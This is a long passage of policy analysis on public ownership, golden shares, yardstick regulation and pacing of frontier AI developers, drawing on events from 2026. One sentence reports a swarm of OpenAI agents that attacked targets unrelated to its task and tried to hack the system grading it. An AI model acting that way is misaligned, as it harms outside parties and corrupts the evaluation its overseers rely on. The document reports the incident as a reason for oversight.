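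Such a fallback can reduce leakage. Suppose customers would have used 100 units of Fable 5, each carrying one unit of risk. During the suspension, 60 units move to Opus 4.8, which is half as risky, 25 move to a rival model as risky as Fable 5, and customers give up the other 15. Risk at Anthropic falls by 70 and risk at the rival rises by 25, a leakage rate of 36%. If Opus 4.8 were unavailable and those 60 units also went to the rival, leakage would be 85%. An owner that withdraws a dangerous model should therefore keep a safer one available.

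The suspension's effect on usage and revenue is hard to isolate. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every system that called on the suspended models and prepare to block or reroute it, but also to check their contracts and data rules before switching. Anthropic could still have lost sales, but any lasting damage was not large enough to stop its rise. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion shortly before the order, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November.

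The order also penalised Anthropic for being open about its models' dangers. The company had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for broad release and had advertised the safeguards on Fable 5. The security researcher Peter Girnus told his followers that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government eventually believes you. If other developers drew that lesson, they would have reason to publish less about the dangers of their own models, which would weaken the race to the top.

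#### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI soon lost its advantage. According to Fortune (2026), officials judged that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic, and OpenAI delayed the full launch and split access into restricted tiers. The company gave the government a preview and released the models more widely in July.

Anthropic was selling Fable 5 again on 1 July, so OpenAI's delay may have helped Anthropic recover customers. There is no clear estimate of that effect, and the two delays overlapped so closely that changes in either company's market share would be hard to interpret. The case provides better evidence of how rivals behave. OpenAI accepted a government review soon after Anthropic had faced one, but officials' demands explain this better than Anthropic's example does.

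#### Why an owner might have a different effect

No shareholder restrained its own firm in any of these cases. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer limits, and a government with a controlling stake in Anthropic could have used its votes to remove them. Officials imposed the two delays, and they could impose similar restrictions on any American developer. Competitors that saw Fable 5 go offline had reason to think they might be next and to be careful, but they would have no such fear of a standard that an owner imposed on its own firm.

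The delays were also short and unexpected. Customers could wait two or three weeks for a model to return, and competitors had no time to hire staff or build data centres. Competitors would have that time if an owner announced a lasting restriction, but the owner could also plan for it, prepare a safer substitute and accept lower profits while customers adjusted. The cases show roughly how a brief interruption affects a strong company, but little about what years of restraint would do.

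### The call to pace the frontier

In July, a letter from AI researchers warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune reported. That September, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. The second is his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it.

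His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them alone.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. | Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of others. |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. | The leading companies have to act together, with government support. |
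| Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. | Governments have to negotiate and find ways to verify compliance. |

The first step reduces Anthropic's lead only a little, because the company can keep training models while it gives evaluators desks, documents and computer access. The limits on progress would shrink its lead much more if it adopted them alone, and Amodei treats them as a matter for the whole industry. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A joint agreement also carries legal risk. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and three other companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

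By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei then called for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI systems, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. This sequence is some evidence that a company can make a practice more acceptable by adopting it first, but the call for legislation also shows where Anthropic thinks its example is not enough.

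#### Who benefits if everyone slows down

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was winning the race and had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, and it could easily comply with rules based on what it already does.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival and both slow to half speed. The rival then needs four months to reach Anthropic's present position. A uniform slowdown therefore preserves the order of the companies and gives the leader more time to sell a product that nobody else can match. The slowdown may still be a good idea, since the extra time could also go into safety research. But rivals have a reason to ask for something in return, and a proposal from the leader will look self-serving even if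 the safety case for it is sound.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them inside banks and the government can impose large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic might earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn, and would eventually apply for a job at the company. If the industry paid evaluators as much as its own employees, they would depend on the companies they were supposed to check. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

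A public owner could solve some of these problems at its own firm. It could pay the evaluators itself, give them access that managers cannot withdraw, and bar them from joining the firm for a period afterwards. Evaluators at other developers would still need the company's permission unless a law required it to give them access.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, according to Karpf. Their support shows that a leading company can change what its rivals are willing to endorse. It is weaker evidence of what they will do, because they can endorse a joint slowdown without yet having to slow down.

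### When restraint attracts followers

A constrained developer can lose customers and still make the industry safer if its rivals, which handle most of the activity, copy a small part of what it does. The spread of safety policies suggests that they are most likely to copy measures that are cheap, visible and easy to describe, such as testing before release, publishing risk reports and screening for weapons requests. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect alone and at reasonable cost. Recruits and customers can reward visible measures, and legislators can require them of every developer. An owner helps by publishing the methods and their costs, and by keeping the firm close enough to the frontier that competitors cannot dismiss its safety standard as an excuse for poor products.

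A firm is more likely to fall behind when the standard forbids what a large customer wants, as in the Pentagon dispute, or requires a pause in development longer than the firm's lead. Rivals are unlikely to copy the standard in either case because they gain by doing the opposite. Even Anthropic, which endorses the race to the top more openly than any other developer, stopped promising to pause alone. A public owner could likewise impose the less burdensome safeguards at once but make a long pause depend on a law or agreement that also binds the firm's closest competitors.

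## Publicly owned firms as a standard of comparison for private ones

If a private developer tells Congress that a month of testing would ruin it, and a publicly owned one tests for a month and still makes money, legislators have reason to doubt the claim. Economists have described two ways a public firm can influence private ones, and people often confuse them. The public firm can compete with private firms and take their customers if they charge too much, or a regulator can use some firms' costs to decide what another firm may earn, even if the firms never compete.

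### Discipline through competition

According to Coloma's *Mergers and Acquisitions in Mixed-Oligopoly Markets* (2006), the public firm in Merrill and Schneider's *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries* (1966) disciplines its rivals through its price.

Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, worked out a policy that makes this discipline complete. The government firm calculates the total output Q* at which the price equals the cost of each firm's last unit. It then announces that it will make up any shortfall:

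Public firm's output = Q* − private firms' output

Suppose the price is 100 minus total sales, and each firm's tenth unit costs 10, its twentieth costs 20 and so on. Three private firms would each sell 20 units at a price of 40. If one of them becomes public and announces that it will bring total sales to 75, the price is 25 whatever the other two do. If a private firm cuts its sales from 25 units to 15, the public firm sells ten more and the price stays the same. Each private firm therefore does best by selling 25 units.

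A public firm also gives the government information. Harris and Wiens point out that the firm knows its own costs, and therefore something about the costs of similar firms, while a regulator often has to rely on what private firms tell it.

Competition pressures private firms only on things their customers care about. Customers may leave a developer that overcharges them or leaks their data, but few will leave because its model could help a stranger build a weapon. A careful public competitor therefore does little to reduce that danger at other firms. A public firm can also compete unfairly. Sappington and Sidak (2003) found in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* that a firm less interested in profit may have stronger incentives to sell below cost. Such pricing could drive out careful rivals along with careless ones.

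### Shleifer's yardstick

A regulator that pays a monopoly whatever it spends gives it no reason to spend less. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed paying each firm according to the costs of similar firms instead. If there are N firms and firm j has a cost of cⱼ per unit, the price firm i may charge is

pᵢ = Σcⱼ / (N − 1)

where the sum covers every firm except i. The regulator also pays firm i the average amount that the other firms spent on bringing their costs down.

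| Firm | Cost per unit | Price it may charge | Profit or loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14.50 | +4.50 |
| B | 12 | 13.50 | +1.50 |
| C | 17 | 11.00 | −6.00 |

If firm C cuts its cost from 17 to 12, its price stays at 11 and its loss per unit falls from 6 to 1. It keeps the whole saving, so with sales of 100 units it would spend up to 500 to make the cut. A's price then falls to 12 and B's to 11, which pushes them to cut costs too. If the firms are identical, they all settle on the efficient level of cost and none makes a profit. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance how much they could save.

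The rule works without any public firm, but an honest public firm can protect it from collusion. The compared firms all gain if they agree to keep their costs high. Chong and Huet (2006) found that two firms that deal with each other repeatedly have a harder time sustaining collusion when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. Suppose the true cost is 10 but three private firms all report 20. Each may then charge 20. If one of the three is public and reports 10, the other two may each charge only 15.

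### Applying the rule to safety

A yardstick based on cost alone would make AI less safe. Testing raises a developer's costs but not the price it may charge, so each developer would test as little as possible. In *Can Yardstick Competition Reduce Waiting Times?*, Savva, Tezcan and Yildiz (2019) proved a similar result for hospital emergency departments. If payment depends only on costs, every hospital provides the minimum capacity and patients wait too long. They propose adding a payment based on how a hospital's speed compares with the average speed of the others.

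For AI, let hᵢ be the number of serious incidents per million users at firm i, uᵢ its users in millions, and v the cost to society of one incident. The regulator could add

Safety payment = v × uᵢ × (average h at the other firms − hᵢ)

Suppose three developers have ten million users each, an incident costs society $1 million, and their incident rates are 2, 3 and 7. The safest receives $30 million, the next receives $15 million, and the most dangerous pays $45 million. If the most dangerous developer cut its rate to 3, it would pay $5 million, so it would gain from any safeguard that did this for less than $40 million.

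A public owner cannot impose such payments on firms it does not control. A regulator would need a law to collect the money, though a government department could build a similar comparison into its contracts. Publishing the comparison without payments would be weaker, but it would still show legislators and recruits which firm was behind. AI companies have already copied some of one another's more visible safeguards.

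### How yardsticks have worked in practice

The best-known public firm used as a standard for private ones is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation created in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted its prices to show what private electricity companies could afford to charge. The TVA sold power to households well below the usual rates, and private companies nearby soon cut theirs. But electricity was getting cheaper elsewhere too, and the federal government was tightening its regulation of private utilities, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in rates the TVA caused.

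Private power companies objected that the Tennessee Valley Authority's prices did not reflect costs they had to pay. The TVA paid no federal income tax, could borrow cheaply, and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. If a dam costs $10 million a year and produces a billion kilowatt-hours, the power costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. If accountants assign 40% of the dam's cost to flood control, the power costs 0.6 cents. A public AI developer could mislead in the same way if government laboratories tested its models for free and it then reported that testing was cheap.

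Since 1983, Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, has used something close to Shleifer's rule. It pays hospitals a flat rate per patient, based on the average national cost of treating each diagnosis. Critics feared that hospitals would save money by discharging patients too early. Tangerås (2002) reports in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* that average stays fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that patients left hospital sicker than before. Part of that fall may have come before the new payments began.

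Chile provides better causal evidence on public competition. Public pharmacies opened across the country between 2015 and 2018, and *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) compared local markets to measure their effect. A 2021 version of the study (González, Atal and colleagues) also used a field experiment. The public pharmacies charged about a third of private prices for the same drugs but offered lower quality. Private pharmacies lost only 4% of their sales, according to Columbia Business School, and they raised their prices.

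The market had split between people who switched to the public pharmacies and saved money, and people who stayed with private ones and paid more. Overall, however, Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2021) estimated that public pharmacies across the whole country would reduce consumers' yearly spending on drugs by 1.6%, a saving 52% greater than the cost of the policy.

Something similar could happen in AI if a public developer attracts the customers who care most about safety. Its rivals would be left with customers who care less, and would have less reason to be careful.

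### Whether public firms are safer

A public firm is a useful standard only if it behaves at least as well as private firms. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether public owners behave as well as private ones under American environmental law. They compared public and private owners of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

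| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air-quality rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent air-quality violations | 20% more likely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health rules | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more |
| Fine after an air-quality violation | about 20% less likely |
| Formal penalty after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

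The first of these differences is small in absolute terms. About 11% of power plants and hospitals broke air-quality rules in a given year, so 9% more means roughly one extra violator per hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included other kinds of large polluters, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

They adjusted for each facility's size and record, for local incomes and poverty, and for differences between states and years. But ownership was not randomly assigned, and public bodies may run the facilities that private companies do not want. The water-testing result is the most informative about management, because a missed test is usually the staff's fault, while polluted rivers can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

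Konisky and Teodoro think politics explains the difference. A public manager often needs elected officials to approve higher prices or new spending, and a fine punishes the taxpayers the regulator is meant to protect. Public bodies also have powerful allies. After the TVA lost in court because its Tellico Dam violated environmental law, Congress exempted the dam.

This does not mean selling public facilities would fix the problem. One of the researchers told Indiana University that privatisation was "not the only solution" and that public agencies could also receive stronger incentives and more help to comply.

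Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, and many had no competitors. A publicly controlled AI company could raise money from investors and would have to compete for customers, so it might have less trouble paying for safety. The findings on penalties are more worrying for AI, because a government shareholder already has a financial reason to be lenient.

#### State and township coal mines in China

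Chinese coal mining gives the opposite result. Large state-owned mines operated alongside small township and village mines, which local collectives or private investors ran with much less supervision. Official figures from the mid-2000s show roughly one death per million tonnes at the large state mines and more than five at the township mines.

Ownership explains only part of this gap, because the state mines were also larger and had more machinery. A mechanised mine needs fewer workers per tonne, so deaths per tonne overstate the difference in risk to each miner. If a township mine had six times as many deaths per tonne but employed three times as many workers per tonne, each miner faced only twice the risk. However, mine owners routinely falsified death counts to avoid fines and closures, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*. If small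 mines hid more deaths, the true gap may have been wider.

When a coverage gap expands, the national death rate can rise even if no individual mine becomes more dangerous. The township mines' share of Chinese coal production rose from 17% in 1979 to 46% in 1997, according to the Jamestown Foundation. If the death rate stayed at six per million tonnes in township mines and one in all others, that shift would raise the national rate from 1.85 to 3.3.

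Only part of this shift could count as leakage, because safety rules were not the main reason for it. The state mines had too many workers and had to support millions of pensioners, so they could not meet demand, and Beijing let private investors supply the rest. Those investors had little legal protection, which gave them a reason to take quick profits instead of spending on safety. A publicly owned AI developer with heavy obligations could lose market share in the same way, even if its safety standard cost little.

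### What a public AI developer could reveal

A publicly owned AI developer could publish how much it spends on testing each model, how many days testing adds to a release, and how many serious incidents follow. Private developers know their own figures but have reasons to keep them secret or exaggerate the cost and delay. If the publicly owned developer spent $20 million and three weeks testing a model, a competitor that claimed to need $200 million and six months would have to explain the difference.

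Incident rates are the hardest of these figures to compare, because a developer that looks harder for incidents finds more of them. Suppose a public developer has 50 serious incidents and detects 40, while a rival has 100 and detects 20. The rival would appear twice as safe, even though it had twice as many serious incidents. A fair comparison requires a common definition of an incident, the same detection methods, and auditors who can inspect each company's records.

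Chance also has a large effect on the rates when incidents are rare. In the example of the three developers, rates of 2 and 3 per million users correspond to 20 and 30 incidents a year. Two equally safe developers, each averaging 25 incidents a year, would differ by at least ten in nearly one year out of five. The developer with 70 incidents is clearly worse, but the order of the other two could easily reverse the following year.

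Every developer should have zero catastrophes, so counting them cannot show which developer is safest. A regulator would have to compare warning signs instead, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards. Developers could then train their models to do well on those tests, so testers would need to keep some tests secret and change the tests often.

#### Why a firm behind the frontier reveals little

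Comparing firms is informative only to the extent that they face the same conditions. Tangerås splits a firm's productivity into a part it shares with the whole industry and a part of its own, and comparing firms helps the regulator estimate the shared part. A developer a year behind the leader shares little with it in testing new abilities. The follower might spend $20 million using tests that others have already designed, while the leader spends $80 million inventing tests for abilities that no earlier model had, so the difference would not prove that the leader was wasting money.

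The effects of delay are even less comparable. If the fourth-best model arrives a month late, few customers will notice, but the leader could lose first place. A public developer in fourth place could therefore spend a month on testing without losing much, but this wouldn't show that the leader could do the same.

Shleifer's rule can allow for differences that a regulator can observe. Medicare, for example, pays hospitals different amounts for different diagnoses. A regulator could likewise group AI models by capability and compare testing costs only within each group. But a public developer behind the frontier would have no model in the most capable group.

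A lagging developer can still provide a good standard for measures that depend less on a model's abilities. For example, checking customers' identities costs about the same whether the model is the best in the world or the fifth best.

### Turning failed AI companies into national laboratories

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (August 2026) proposed a way to create a public developer without buying a successful one. They argued that leading AI models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and resemble one another, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. They said the government should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail after investors conclude that they cannot make lasting profits.

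The proposal would split each company in two. Researchers would develop models in something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, while local or regional public bodies would run the computing as a utility, like water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

Their condition looks unlikely to be met soon for Anthropic, after its successful stock market listing in November. They admit the timing is uncertain, and a plan made before a crash would be more useful than one improvised during it.

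Schneier and Sanders want the models of such a national laboratory to be transparent and accountable to the public, so the laboratory could publish the testing costs and incident records that a listed company would rather keep private. If several regional operators ran the same models, a regulator could also compare the operators with one another, much as Shleifer proposed for local monopolies.

But other parts of the plan would probably push the laboratory behind the frontier, where it would reveal less. Schneier and Sanders would set pay at civil service levels, let dissatisfied researchers leave, limit training according to its cost and public benefit, and give up the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. If Google or Meta survived the crash and kept paying millions, many of the best researchers would go to them. The laboratory could keep up more easily if the whole industry had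 to cut back.

Public ownership would not guarantee careful work. The Department of Energy oversees most of America's national laboratories, and Davies and Probst write in *Regulating Government* that its nuclear sites are the country's worst hazardous-waste problems. Much of that waste comes from decades of secret weapons production, so a more open laboratory might do better. It would still need inspectors who did not answer to the department overseeing it.

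A laboratory that fell behind could still test other developers' models and publish what the tests cost. It would need experienced staff and access to those models, but would not have to train its own frontier model.

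## Compelled equity stakes and golden shares

Congress could close the domestic part of the coverage gap by making every large American developer hand over shares. In the earlier example of six developers, a fund that controlled the two largest covered 50% of frontier compute, and controlling all four American developers would raise that to 75%. In the sales model with six equal firms, covering four firms instead of two doubles the fall in total sales, but the leakage rate drops only from 80% to 67% because the two foreign firms can still expand.

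Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill of this kind on 18 June 2026. By August it had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. But it is the most detailed plan so far for compelled public ownership of AI, and anyone drafting a successor would face the same problems.

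### How the bill would take half of each company

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make companies pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of their equity in every class of share. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100. An investor with ten of the original shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%. The company would have to issue the new shares even if its charter forbade it.

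The tax also applies to later share issues. A company that sells a million new shares, or gives them to staff, must issue another million to the fund. The same rule applies when employees exercise options they received before the law passed. A company that underpays would owe 60% of its equity instead of 50%.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists that congressional leaders supply, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One must know AI and another must represent public safety or national security. The commission would send as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allow. Other shareholders could not sue these directors for putting public safety ahead of profit. The bill lists public safety as one of five goals, alongside worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability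 and financial solvency, and does not rank them.

Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per American, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The annual payout would total $350 billion, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to all their shareholders. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Commissioners who had promised the public a yearly cheque would be under pressure to favour growth over caution.

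### Which developers the bill would reach

The tax applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations. Related companies count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the tax by splitting into smaller companies.

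The threshold easily covers a large laboratory such as Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and so passes it in little more than a day. The rule that an AI company may not conduct, finance or belong to any other kind of business is harder to apply. Alphabet would have to split Google DeepMind and its AI data centres from its search business within 90 days, whereas AT&T took two years to break itself up in the 1980s. Read literally, the rule would also force Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to sell theirs in Anthropic. One clause postpones the tax until the separation is complete. The next imposes it on the separated company by the deadline at the latest, but if Alphabet missed the deadline, there might be no separated company to tax.

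A laboratory that has raised $5 billion but has no sales would owe nothing, because investors' money does not count as receipts from AI business. It could train the most dangerous model in the country, and the commission would have no vote. Once its sales passed $200 million, it would have 90 days to comply, but by then the model would have existed for months. Congress could close this gap by also covering any company that trains a model using more than a set amount of compute. The bill already uses a compute threshold, but only to decide which sales count.

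An open-weight publisher with few sales also avoids the compelled stake. Suppose a start-up gives away a powerful model and earns $40 million a year from technical support. Its receipts are a fifth of the threshold, although its model may have millions of users. A non-profit publisher would avoid the stake even with high receipts, because it has no stock for the public owner to take half of.

The fourth case is a foreign firm that sells in the United States. The definition is not limited to American companies, so a Chinese developer with enough sales would seem to owe half its stock. But an American law cannot create shares in a Chinese company, and the penalties are mostly additional shares, plus $1 million for failing to file a return. If the developer sold through an American subsidiary, the fund might get half of the subsidiary's stock but no vote in the developer itself.

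The U.S. Senate bill's anti-inversion rules suggest that its drafters did not expect the tax to reach foreign companies, since such rules would hardly be necessary if it already covered all of them. An inversion is a deal in which a company moves its legal home abroad by letting a foreign company acquire it. Under the bill, the new foreign parent would still count as American if the old shareholders held more than 50% of it, or if its managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. A company with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt from these rules. The rules also do not apply to founders who resign and start a new company abroad, because nobody acquires an American company.

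The bill misses some developers but covers many companies that don't train frontier models, including chipmakers, data-centre operators and makers of industrial robots. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) calls the set of affected companies "massive". The commission would have to choose directors for all of them.

### What half the votes can do

Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, a merger or a change to the charter normally needs a majority of all outstanding votes. With exactly half the votes, the fund could therefore block either decision but could not approve one alone.

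Board elections depend on turnout. If the owners of 80% of the private shares vote, the fund casts 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%, and can fill the whole board. But if founders own most of the private shares and always vote, the result may be a tie, in which case the sitting directors normally stay.

The fund's directors might not be able to stop a dangerous release even with five of the board's ten votes. A tied vote defeats any proposal, but that doesn't help if the chief executive can release models without asking the board. The directors would need a sixth vote to adopt a rule requiring board approval for releases. They could bargain for that vote by refusing to approve budgets or new shares. The power "to stand up and say no" that Sanders described to reporters is therefore weak over decisions that do not reach the board.

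With exactly half the votes, the fund could also lose its position by selling a single share to a private investor. This conflicts with the suggestion in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence.

The bill's clause on competition creates a deeper problem for safety. It bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. If the commission made OpenAI, Anthropic and the new Google laboratory each test for a month before release, all three would release later than they otherwise would, and a customer or a dissatisfied shareholder could argue that this is coordination. The American Action Forum makes the opposite complaint, that nobody could enforce the clause when every director has the same goals. The bill is meant to bring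 all developers under one owner, but it leaves unclear whether that owner may hold them to the same safety standard. An exception for published safety requirements would settle the question.

### Golden shares in the United States, Europe and China

An owner that wants mainly to block decisions needs only a golden share, not half of a company. The best American example dates from June 2025, when Trump approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. The share lets the government appoint one independent director, and it can block cuts to the investment the companies promised, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The companies' announcement of the deal also listed these decisions:

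- changing U.S. Steel's name or moving its headquarters
- moving its legal home, production or jobs out of the country
- buying a competing American business
- closing or idling American plants, in some cases
- certain decisions on trade, labour and buying materials abroad

The share has already had an effect. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company that Trump would use his veto. Two months later the White House (2025) announced that Trump had named a Commerce Department official to exercise the share's powers and appointed the director.

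The US Steel charter gives the veto to Trump personally while he is president and to federal agencies afterwards, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. At a steel plant, this mostly affects who bargains over jobs, but the same arrangement at an AI developer would let one politician decide whether a model was safe enough to release, with no duty to consult anyone who had tested it.

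European courts have limited such discretion. Britain has a golden share in the arms maker BAE Systems and France has one in the defence company Thales, but in other industries the European Court of Justice has often ruled that special shares unlawfully restrict the free movement of capital. In 2002 it ruled against a French share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which required ministers' approval for large shareholdings but set no criteria for their decisions. On the same day it upheld Belgian shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could object only to decisions that threatened the energy supply, had to do so within a fixed time and give reasons, and could be challenged in court. The court ruled against a British share in the airport operator BAA in 2003 and against the special protections of Germany's Volkswagen law in 2007. A French golden share in Mistral AI would have a much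 better chance of surviving a legal challenge if it resembled the Belgian ones.

China uses small stakes much more widely. State-backed funds buy about 1% of an internet company's Chinese subsidiary as "special management shares", often with a board seat and a say over content. In 2020, one such fund reportedly paid 10.7 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for 1% of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo. In 2021, another bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. ByteDance is also a leading AI developer, but the subsidiary runs news and video apps, and censorship is the better-documented purpose of the stake. It is hard to tell how much the shares achieve, because Chinese regulators can also give these companies direct orders. But a government can use such stakes to place a director at many firms for very little money.

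### What a safety golden share could veto

A golden share for an AI developer could cover a short list of decisions, each with a condition that the company can meet.

| Decision | Consent the owner may withhold |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model above a named danger threshold, or using it widely inside the company | Until outside testers have had four weeks with the model and delivered a report |
| Publishing the weights of such a model | Indefinitely |
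| Weakening the safety policy or abolishing the board's safety committee | Until the company has published the change and its reasons |
| Dismissing the head of safety or ending outside testers' access | Until the owner's director has heard from the people affected |
| Selling the company, or transferring model weights to another firm | Until the buyer accepts the same golden share |

These conditions would give the owner more influence than a plain veto, because the firm would have to give testers access if it wanted to release the model. The share would be less effective if the firm trained a dangerous model and kept it within a small research group, because that would not require anyone's consent. An additional veto over very large training runs would help, but it would also involve the owner in far more of the firm's daily work.

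The Belgian cases suggest some limits on a golden share. The company could treat 30 days without an objection from the owner as consent, except for publishing weights. The owner would give its reasons for any objection in writing, and the company could appeal to a court. An agency with technical staff, rather than the president, would hold the share, and it would have no say over prices or how a model discusses politics.

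U.S. Steel issued a golden share because the government could otherwise have blocked a merger that both companies wanted. An AI developer that needs no government approval has much less reason to issue one. Congress could instead require a golden share from every company that trains a model above a compute threshold. This requirement would cover even a laboratory with no revenue, and private shareholders would keep the profits.

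A Congress that could pass a law forcing developers to give the government a share could also require testing directly. The share offers more flexibility, because its owner can respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee. A charter can also bind the company's foreign subsidiaries. But the flexibility is dangerous too, because an official could use it to press the company for a favour.

### Large stakes that bring little control

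The government can also own a large stake in a company with almost no control over it. In August 2025 it agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no governance or information rights, and would vote with the board on most matters. Of the money, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips, according to Notebookcheck.

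A government's promise to vote its shares with the board strengthens the managers. Suppose Intel's other shareholders, with 90.1% of the votes, oppose the board by 55% to 45%. The government's 9.9% would turn the board's loss into a win of 50.4% to 49.6%. Intel warned in a filing that the stake reduces other shareholders' voting rights, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

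The Intel deal gave the government a warrant, a right to buy up to another 5% of the company at $20 a share within five years. The government can use it only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. When the market price is well above $20, selling control of the factories would cost the other shareholders money. An AI developer could issue a similar warrant that takes effect if it abandons its safety policy. Unlike a veto, the warrant would not require an official to act before the decision, but a company might accept the cost if it expected enough profit from a new model.

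Even a majority stake may bring little control if the owner chooses not to use it. The US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis for roughly 60% of the company, and lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The Obama administration helped choose a new board but publicly promised not to run the company.

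#### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic separates voting rights from financial rights more thoroughly than Intel does. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
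| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Their combined stake is roughly 10% of the company and would fall to about 2% if they gave away the 80% they have pledged. Their one Class F share would keep all its votes, and new stock cannot dilute it.

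A public fund that bought Anthropic's Class A shares would have influence in only a few situations. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a fund with most of the Class A shares would win. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a new majority shareholder would need years to replace the directors the trust does not elect. The trust would still elect most of the board.

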